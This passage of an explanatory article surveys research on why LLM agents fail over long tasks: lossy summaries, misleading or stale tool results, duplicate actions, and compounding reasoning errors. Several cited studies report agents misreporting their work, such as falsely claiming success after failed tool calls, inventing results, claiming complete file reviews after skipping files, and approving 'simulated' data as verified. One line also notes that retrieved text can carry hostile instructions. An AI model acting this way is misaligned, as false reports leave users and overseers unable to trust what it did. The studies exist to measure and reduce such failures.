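where p is the probability of a token given the summary, q is its probability given the full history, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the parcel agent has two options, to ask the shopkeeper or to dispatch the parcel. With the full history, it would dispatch 2% of the time, but with a summary that omits her rule, it would do so 60% of the time. The distortion is then about 1.7. If the summary keeps the rule and the agent dispatches 3% of the time, it is about 0.002. The training penalises summaries with a high distortion and also trains the agent to act as it would have with the full history.

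This raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 4.6 points on a web-search benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on task success alone. That baseline makes for a cleaner comparison than an untrained model would, but the result covers only one small model.

A reward for completed tasks encourages a model to preserve the shopkeeper's rule only if the test checks for it. Otherwise, the reward might favour summaries that use the space for something else. The distortion signal can penalise losing the rule, but only if the agent reaches the decision to dispatch before the next compaction. Training may therefore be a good way to preserve facts an agent uses constantly, but a rule that matters once, at the end of a long job, is safer outside the summary.

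## How do tool observations mislead a model?

If a summary drops the stock count, the parcel agent can query the database again. The new observation helps only if the agent sends the right request, gets a correct and complete reply, reads it properly and acts before the stock changes. The table shows one stock check from the request to the dispatch.

| Stage | Failure | In the parcel case | What the agent sees |
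|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Wrong arguments | The agent asks about floor lamps instead of desk lamps | A normal reply, or an error if the shop has no such product |
| Running the tool | No result | The database doesn't answer in time | A timeout |
| Running the tool | Error | The database doesn't recognise the product code | An error message |
| Reply | Partial result | The count covers one of two warehouses | Usually a normal reply |
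| Reply | Wrong or outdated result | The count is from last night | A normal reply |
| Reading | Misread result | The 14 lamps are on order from the supplier, and the agent takes them for stock | A normal reply |
| Use | Result overtaken by events | The shop had 14 lamps at nine and has none at eleven | A reply that was correct |

Only a timeout and an error message are clear signs that something went wrong.

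### Wrong arguments

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) identifies six kinds of failure from 27 papers on agents. The first is errors in choosing tools and filling in their arguments, which are the values the agent supplies in a call, such as a product code.

An agent may also fail to make a tool call it needs. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. The best combination of model and agent software scored 74.8% for acting and answering correctly. Among the stronger models, 52–57% of failures were missing calls, such as not checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Weaker models more often picked the wrong tool or kept repeating an unsuitable call. Software that checked each call before it ran recovered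 19.9% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent platforms they tested.

A tool call's arguments can come from the user's request, the tool's documentation or an earlier tool's reply. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how faults in each source affect the arguments. They collected 600 correct runs for each of four models, then altered the inputs in 15 ways and compared the new arguments with the originals. The table shows how often, in percent, the new arguments departed from the user's task, for example by setting the region to the US when the user had asked about Australia.

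| Altered input | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request without its first detail | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Documentation with wrong data types | 46.0 | 49.0 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
| Tool reply with meaningless field names | 18.3 | 19.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Tool reply with field names in a different style | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Tool reply with broken formatting | 19.2 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

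When a request left out a detail, the models often made one up, as the parcel agent did with the province. Altered tool replies did less harm, and the table probably overstates that harm because it has no row for unaltered inputs. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo went off task about as often when a field name was written as "stockCount" instead of "stock_count" as when the names were removed altogether, though the change in spelling should make little difference.

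Broken formatting had a clearer effect on GPT-4o-mini, which left out needed arguments in 9.5% of runs, compared with 5.2–6.0% after the other changes to tool replies. The "butterfly effect" in the title refers to a small error that spreads through later calls. More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of error, which fits that idea but doesn't prove that one error caused the next. The models tested are also old.

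### Error messages and missing tools

Agents sometimes fail to use an error message that contains the solution. For example, a database might reject "desk lamp" and list the valid product codes, so the agent only has to pick one. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) found over 70 cases in more than 1.5 million lines of agent logs where an agent misused a tool although the error message listed the valid options. Some agents acknowledged the error and then repeated the call. These cases don't establish how common the problem is without a count of the errors that agents handled well.

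One remedy adds the lesson from each error to the agent's standing instructions while the agent is still working. The complete system raised the score on GAIA, a set of research tasks, from 32.7% to 57.0%. Writing such lessons, from both errors and inefficient runs, accounted for only about 5 points of that gain on its own. The largest gain, 10.9 points, came from running two versions of the agent and counting a task as solved if either succeeded.

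Agents can waste even more effort on a tool that no longer exists. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 200 versions of a simulated online shop from 50 sequences of changes. Each sequence started from the same shop, then added features and shortcuts between existing data, and removed some tools. They scored agents on the share of each task's steps they completed. GPT-5's score was 0.56 in the original shop and 0.45 after the removals, while its tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6. Li and colleagues attribute the extra calls to repeated attempts to use removed tools. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.37 without an increase in calls. Of the five models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, and only slightly.

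The removals may not explain the whole decline. The final shop also contained the earlier additions, and each version had its own tasks.

Li and colleagues then gave agents a record of work in an earlier version of the shop, either as the full history or as a summary. Most models made fewer calls with this record but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed less. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from both kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full history, but with the summary it did worse and made more calls. Li and colleagues suggest that the summary's claims about the available tools were too general and no longer held after the removals. For example, a summary might state that the shop has a tool when the history contains only one successful call to it on a particular day. They based this explanation on one model's results and didn't test it separately.

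### Results that no tool returned

If the stock database times out and the agent tells the shopkeeper that there are 14 lamps, the agent has invented the number. With a bad observation, the false number is in the tool's reply. A developer can tell the two apart by searching the log of tool replies for the number. Fixing the database corrects the bad observation but doesn't stop the agent from inventing numbers. Pei and colleagues also found inventions in their logs, including one by an agent that hit an error and continued with "Let's assume the file contains...".

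*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report that a tool has failed. It uses 100 tasks, 20 for each of five kinds of failure: a page the tool can't retrieve, a missing attachment, a program that fails to run, denied access, and data too old for the question. The model receives the user's request and a fixed record of the failed call. It can't try again or choose another tool, so the test covers only what the model reports.

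Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline was to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second set added an instruction not to claim anything the model hadn't observed or done. The third, called an evidence contract, required four headings: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table gives the percentage of answers that falsely claimed success.

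| Model | Baseline | Told not to make unsupported claims | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

The share of answers with invented details, such as a quotation from a file the model never saw, fell in the same order, from 28.3% to 14.3% and then 0.8%. Useful answers rose from 74.9% to 98.8% under the contract, so the models weren't avoiding false claims by refusing to help.

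How often the models falsely claimed success depended heavily on the kind of request. In each family, four tasks were neutral and the other 16 put pressure on the model in one of four ways. For the first three models tested (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron), the baseline rate of false success was 85.0% when the task forced a choice between answers. In the parcel case, for example, a shopkeeper might insist on a yes or no about the stock. The rate was also high when the task encouraged the model to conceal the failure, but near zero for neutral requests, urgent ones, and ones that suggested an expected answer. Each type makes up a fifth of the tasks, so the three models' average of 28.5% implies a rate of at most 57.5% for the concealment tasks, and probably not much less.

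Different types of pressure came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Scorers could also easily recognise the contract by its four headings, and the researchers report no second scoring to check the labels. Because every tool in the test failed, the test couldn't show whether an agent under the same contract would be too reluctant to report success when a tool works.

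### Partial and misread results

A partial reply is harder to notice than a failed call. In some of Naik and colleagues' scenarios, the tool leaves out fields or cuts off the content but still reports success. In others, it returns three to five matches when the agent expects one. The agent that took the first 100 products for the whole catalogue had also received a partial reply. Retrieved text can also contain hostile instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the user.

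An agent can also read a fact correctly and then fail to apply it. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that click through screens and confirm an action on a final review page. In some tasks, a fact the agent saw along the way makes the action harmful. *SEAM* restores runs to their exact state at the review page and asks the agent whether to submit or stop.

Agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the fact was on the review page, and harmful confirmations fell by 17–27 points. They answered "stop" in only 2–14% when the fact was in an email they had read several steps earlier, and the question barely changed what they did. Repeating the shopkeeper's rule on the dispatch page would therefore probably help the parcel agent more than asking it whether it is sure.

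### When a correct result goes out of date

The parcel agent may get a correct count, read it properly and still try to send a lamp that the shop no longer has. Suppose the following happens on Tuesday 3 March.

| Time | Event | Lamps in stock | Latest count in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The agent queries the database | 14 | 14 |
| 09:40:00 | A hotel buys 13 lamps | 1 | 14 |
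| 11:00:00 | The shopkeeper confirms the order | 1 | 14 |
| 11:00:02 | The agent queries the database again | 1 | 1 |
| 11:00:04 | Another customer buys the last lamp | 0 | 1 |
| 11:00:06 | The agent books the courier | 0 | 1 |

After the second query, the count was four seconds old instead of two hours old, but it was still wrong when the agent acted. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

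Opportunities for this error are common. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks with at least two tool calls, in settings such as banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information from an earlier one being unchanged, though that information may not change often in practice. In the messaging tasks, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds, and combining them into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. The gap shrinks because the model no longer takes a turn between the calls, so this works only when the model doesn't need to reason about the first result.

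*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that scripts and timers can also change a web page while the model is still deciding what to do, so its click lands on a version it hasn't seen.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a change during a task. The agent had to choose a clinic appointment using information from email, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent saw a session's location, the software moved the session without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page had a reminder to check and a link to the record, and in 15 when the page showed the new location.

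In a second test, the agent had to approve an insurance claim for

approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

and the limit changed after the agent had first seen it. With a claim of $900 and a deductible of $100, an agent that still uses an old limit of $1,000 approves $800. If the limit is now $600, it has overpaid by $200. Here Claude Opus 5 looked up the limit again without a prompt and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 right, or 9 when the approval page displayed the current policy.

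These are small samples from one simulated workplace, and the gain for Sonnet was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. But the same Opus model checked again in one application and not in the other, so a developer can't count on it to recheck. Displaying the current value at the moment of decision worked better than a reminder, as one would expect from *SEAM*.

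### Checking before an action

Re-reading requires an extra tool call, another run of the model and more text in the context window. This is worthwhile before an action that is hard to undo, such as dispatching a parcel, but wasteful before every minor step. Re-reading still leaves a gap before the action, as the timeline shows.

A database can close the gap between the check and the change by doing both in a single operation. The agent's software sends an instruction to remove one lamp from stock only if at least one remains.

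*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared such checks on 16 operations in PostgreSQL, a common database. In most trials, another program made a change just before the agent's software wrote to the database. Some changes made the agent's action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit entry, were harmless. The last column gives the operation's median time in milliseconds.

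| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Software re-reads the record, then writes | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Database writes only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it | 0% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Database writes only if the facts that matter still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Full transaction, which starts again after a conflict | 0% | 0% | 0.68 |

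Re-reading looks useless here because Zheng and colleagues timed each change to fall between the second read and the write. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with re-reading, compared with as many as 66% without a check in one busy test. The software re-read the record immediately before writing, without running the model in between. An agent that re-reads through an ordinary tool call and then takes several seconds to respond leaves a much longer gap between the read and the write.

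The database takes negligible time compared with the model. Unnecessary interruptions matter more. If the stock falls from 14 to 9, a check for any change stops the sale of one lamp, although the shop has plenty. A check on only the facts that matter allows the sale, but someone has to list those facts. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the check missed all five. Likewise, a check on stock wouldn't detect that the shopkeeper had withdrawn her confirmation.

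The software itself should also track what the agent saw. In one version of the test, the model had to copy the database record's version number into its request. Small models sometimes wrote a different number, and the database accepted the write if the record had since reached that number. This let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases, compared with none when the software tracked the version itself.

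When an agent's action is blocked, the agent needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in cases where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. Giving them the current record instead lowered the rate to 26.6%. Adding a message that a required condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and also naming the condition and its current value lowered it to 1.6%.

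### Checking after an action

Suppose the agent asks the courier to collect the parcel and gets a timeout. The courier may never have received the request, or may have accepted it and failed to send a reply. If the agent repeats the request, it may book two collections, and if it gives up, it may have booked none.

When the reply to a booking request is lost, the obvious fix is to check the list of bookings before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as payments, email and support tickets. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs if their instructions asked them to act exactly once. Weaker models did so in 18%.

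Checking worked much worse when the first request was still on its way. The strongest models checked, found nothing, tried again and produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate.

Li proves that checking whether a request went through can't by itself prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. If the courier never received the first request, the agent has to send another to finish the job. If the first request is only late, the list of bookings looks the same until it arrives, so an agent that retries in the first case will also retry in the second and book the courier twice.

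With a known limit, the agent can wait for

longest delay of a request + delay before new entries appear in the list

and then look. If a request can take up to 90 seconds and the list runs two minutes behind, that means waiting three and a half minutes after every timeout. In some of Li's tests, requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours to arrive, and even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than a different solution, the idempotency key.

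An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. The service carries out only one request with each key. When Li's services accepted keys on every action, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key out of its first request or changed it when retrying. Software can prevent both mistakes by attaching the keys for the agent.

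*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that computes a key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and an approximate time. If a service doesn't accept keys, the software retries only after checking that the action hasn't succeeded. The paper calls the remaining risk of duplicates a "small window". That may be fair for a fast service, but Li's results suggest that the risk is large whenever a request arrives late.

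The agent's final message is a poor way to detect a duplicate booking. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. Unlike the false claims in Zhu and colleagues' tests, such a report can honestly reflect everything the agent saw, because the second booking may appear only after its last check. The shopkeeper would have to look for it in the courier's own records.

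## When do errors in scratch reasoning build up?

The parcel agent made the duplicate courier booking because of an event it couldn't see, but it can also make mistakes in its own reasoning, where everything is visible to it. It calculated a delivery date of 11 March by assuming a Tuesday dispatch, which the shopkeeper hadn't confirmed. If it then promises the customer that date and tells her which day to stay at home, it may mislead her even if it does each later step correctly.

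Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to detect them. Whether errors build up depends on how often the model makes them, how often it corrects them, and whether an error left in the text makes another more likely.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent of each other, and the model never corrects an error. Then

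chance that all t steps are right = p^t

number of steps completed half the time = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 69 steps without error half the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete 693 steps at the same rate. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

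Now suppose the model immediately corrects a share c of its errors. An uncorrected error occurs in only (1 − p)(1 − c) of the steps, so

number of steps completed half the time = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

| Step accuracy | Share of errors corrected | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 69 |
| 99% | 50% | 138 |
| 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.9% | None | 693 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6,931 |

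A model that catches 90% of its errors immediately does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors and catches none. Its chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, because any error it doesn't catch immediately is never corrected.

The conclusion changes if the model can repair an error many steps later. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, models a run as moving between being on track and off track. If at each step an on-track run has a chance q of leaving the track and an off-track run has a chance r of returning, the chance of being on track settles at r/(q + r). With q at 1% and r at 10%, that is about 91%, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

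Some errors can't be repaired, such as sending a parcel to the wrong address. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add permanent failure to the same model. In their example, which uses illustrative rates rather than measured ones, a run goes off track at 3% of steps, and each step off track has a 5% chance of causing permanent failure. Without any recovery, only about 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each step off track, about 60% do. Even with this recovery, their formula implies that only about 10% would last 500 steps, so recovery delays the decline without stopping it.

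### LeCun's case against language models

The formula is best known from an argument by Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he applies it to tokens. Each new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, so if these chances are independent, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. He called independence "a very strong assumption" but did not soften his conclusion. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that in September 2025 he again called autoregressive models, which generate each token from the earlier ones, "doomed".

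If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, about half of all answers would contain an error after 69 tokens, or a few sentences. Models routinely write much longer correct answers, so either the error rate is far lower or the assumptions are wrong.

A defender of LeCun, quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, gives a better reason to expect errors to grow. Models learn from text written by people. If a model annotating a chess game writes that a player has captured a queen that is still on the board, it has to continue from a mistake that doesn't appear in chess books. It treats the capture as real, and its next moves make even less sense. The defender thought preventing this would take a huge collection of models' mistakes with corrections, which nobody was likely to produce.

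Someone replied in the same discussion that models already revise wrong answers when they reason in writing, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute this point to the writer Gwern. LeCun's defender accepted it for factual errors but still expected trouble once a model's text strayed far from its training data. Reinforcement learning has since weakened that objection, because it trains a model on its own output, including its mistakes, and rewards it for reaching the right result, so nobody has to write the corrections by hand.

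Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute that all tokens matter equally. A poor choice of synonym does no harm, while a wrong "not" can ruin an answer. They separate the k tokens that carry the argument from the rest:

chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − error rate of key tokens)^k × (1 − error rate of other tokens)^(n − k)

where n is the total number of tokens. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the model makes errors only on key ones, 1% of the time. With 20 key tokens, the answer is right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 were key, it would almost never be right.

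This is a good explanation of why LeCun's version is too pessimistic, but the decline is still exponential unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume this slower growth. In the measurements they cite, key tokens make up 5–10% of a text, and if that share stays constant, a text ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one set of tasks.

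### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they are given the plan and knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−30), the total goes from 12 to −18. The model only has to carry out the steps, because the words tell it what to look up and the dictionary contains the numbers.

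The first test covered seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without scratch reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The models looked up numbers and did addition almost perfectly when each task was given on its own, but they got worse when they had to keep a total up to date. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests one possible cause, that attention becomes imprecise in tasks with many similar tokens. A long list of words and totals has many such tokens.

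The accuracy of individual turns also fell as a run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy could have fallen because the history was longer or because it contained the model's own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

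Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

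They suggest that earlier errors lead to later ones because of the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its context. A model that has read several correct totals tends to continue with correct totals, while wrong totals serve as bad examples. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) offers a similar explanation for arithmetic, where models predicted the last digit of an answer better if the digits before it were correct.

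*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this kind of growth:

chance of an error at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the chance of an error when everything before it is correct, and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the chance is 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, and it fails once the result approaches 100%.

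Self-conditioning can't shorten the time to a model's first error, because until then its history contains no errors. Something else must explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, perhaps having to track the total. Self-conditioning matters after the first error, in tasks that tolerate a few mistakes or leave time to fix them, because it makes recovery harder.

### Models that reason first

Qwen3 models with scratch reasoning switched on didn't self-condition, which means making more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't prevent self-conditioning.

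Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned through each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

If the second reason is the main one, the result may not hold for newer services, many of which keep reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment put errors only in past answers, so it didn't test what happens when a model makes an error halfway through its current reasoning and the wrong line stays in the context window until the model finishes.

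Reasoning also increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models increasingly long lists of words and recorded the longest list each model summed correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

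These results are for 2025 models on a very easy task, with only 20 to 50 attempts for each large commercial model. Newer models still lose accuracy over much shorter sequences when the steps are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Anthropic's Claude Code software) each scored about a fifth as much with 13 stages as with only a few. Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Each stage takes far more work than adding a number, so the 13 stages aren't comparable with the earlier figure of 2,176.

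Small models also still struggle to keep track of their place in a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted extra blocks of text into a task that required models to update a written counter at every step. The blocks disrupted the counter far more than the models' work on the current item.

### How an assumption becomes a premise

Errors in an agent's reasoning are usually mistaken beliefs rather than wrong numbers carried through a running total. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else, addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

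The claim that the agent had asked Alex was unsupported from the start. Two tool observations contained evidence of what had happened, but the agent never used them. Every later turn followed from the false claim, because waiting is a sensible response to an unanswered question.

Scratch reasoning makes this easy because its format doesn't separate what a model read from what it assumed. The parcel agent writes both "the carrier takes six working days" and "the parcel leaves on Tuesday" as plain statements, although the shopkeeper supplied only the first, and a later step can use either one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse early mistakes in this way and produce work that is consistent but wrong. Agents also tend to fix the latest problem and leave the original assumption in place.

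Chatbots had a simpler version of this problem before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described models that gave a false first answer and then defended it, a pattern they called snowballing. A model that reasons before answering can avoid committing to an answer so early, but a false line near the start of its reasoning can have the same effect.

### Where the first error enters

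Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together on research questions or programming. They had Claude read the whole record of each run and identify the earliest error that led to the failure.

In the larger of their two collections, which has 88 runs, half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of a run. The failure typically became visible after another two-thirds of the run. In 42% of all the runs, the first error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a lookup result the agent had never obtained. In another 11%, it was an observation that the agent misread or dropped.

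The researchers report checking Claude's choice by hand in only 11 runs, which is a serious weakness. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in those 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. When the gap was larger, Claude usually chose an earlier step, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on. This difference is reasonable because Claude was looking for the origin of the error, while the annotators were looking for the step that decided the outcome.

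In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents mostly ignored it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to some kind of problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

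These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed its mistake and fixed it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Estimating the recovery rate requires an experiment that starts from a known error and records what happens next.

### Recovering from a known error

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 319 saved states from a planning task. In the task, an agent fills in a grid, for example with a meal or venue for each slot of a weekly plan. In every saved state, an agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong slots that held the correct value at the end.

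| What the new agent saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The original history, error included | 50% |
| The same history with a note that contained no useful information | 51% |
| The same history with a note that identified the error and gave the right value | 66% |
| An altered history in which the agent had apparently entered the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value. The note helped because it showed the agent that something still needed fixing. The altered history made the slot look finished while the plan still contained the wrong value, and agents did worse with it than when they could see the original error. The two versions also differed in wording and apparent author, which may explain part of the gap.

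This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who got better results by removing errors from the history. In their running-sum task, non-reasoning models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for a similar approach, splitting long reasoning into segments so that uncertainty doesn't accumulate, but the argument holds only under idealised assumptions.

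Deleting a wrong total removes the error because the total exists only in the conversation. A wrong entry in a plan also exists outside the conversation, so it remains after the record of it is deleted. A fresh start is therefore a good remedy if the parcel agent has only miscalculated a date in its reasoning, but if it has already sent that date to the customer, its context needs to include a record that it did.

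### Checking without new information

A model can try to find its own errors by reading its work again. Suppose such a check corrects a share d of the model's wrong answers but spoils a share f of its right ones. It improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × d > p × f

where p is the accuracy before the check. The more accurate a model is, the more right answers it has to spoil and the fewer wrong ones to fix.

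*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, cites a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model in the study was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. By the inequality above, GPT-3.5 could turn up to about 14% of its right answers into wrong ones and still gain accuracy from checking, while the stronger model could do so with only about 1%. The stronger model's few errors may also have been harder to find. The survey concludes that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can lower accuracy.

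Sinha and colleagues told models keeping a running sum to verify their previous total in each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but ran out of context sooner because the checks used so many tokens. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Checking earlier work can still work well where an error is easy to recognise. It is least useful when checking a step is as hard as doing it, because the model can make the same mistake twice.

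A model may also claim to have checked something when it hasn't. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents asked to review a set of files skipped some of them in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

### Checks from outside

A short program could keep the running total without errors, so code is the obvious choice for arithmetic. Tools can also help with formal proofs. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. If Lean rejects a step, the model can go back and try another, so the error need not be permanent. Miranda proposes testing whether the recoverable model describes language models with such a checker better than LeCun's formula does, but reports no results yet.

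These checks cover only what someone has written down in a form the program can test. A calendar function would confirm that six working days after Tuesday 3 March is Wednesday 11 March, but it wouldn't check whether the parcel leaves on Tuesday. That requires comparing the assumed departure day with the shopkeeper's rule or the courier's record of collections.

A second model can make that comparison only if it looks at the evidence. In 44 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, an agent had verified the work incorrectly. Some verifiers approved an invented fact, and others repeated a bad decision based on the same inputs. A group of agents can also verify a correct answer to the wrong question if the agent that assigned the task misstated it.

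Claude also judged which safeguards could have caught each failure. A separate judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the failure in 74% of the runs, and checking beliefs against the environment could have done so in 43%. Claude most often chose refusing to store any claim without a source as the most direct remedy, mainly because it would have blocked invented claims. These judgments are based on old records, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

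A model may also miss a problem when it receives new information. In another experiment that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. An agent won't notice that a stock count of 14 should be 4 unless it has another figure to compare it with.

### More reasoning and factual errors

Extra reasoning reduces factual errors when a model has the relevant information but hasn't used it. This was true of the letters in DEEPSEEK and often of Vietnam's new provinces, although for the provinces the benefit also depended on where the date appeared.

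Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the context. If Adam Kalai's birthday is in neither, thinking longer won't bring a model closer to the date. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts, from gaps in knowledge, which tend to produce the same wrong answer every time. Taking the most common of several answers raised scores by 17.9 points on a set of school maths problems, but it can't fix an error that most of the attempts share.

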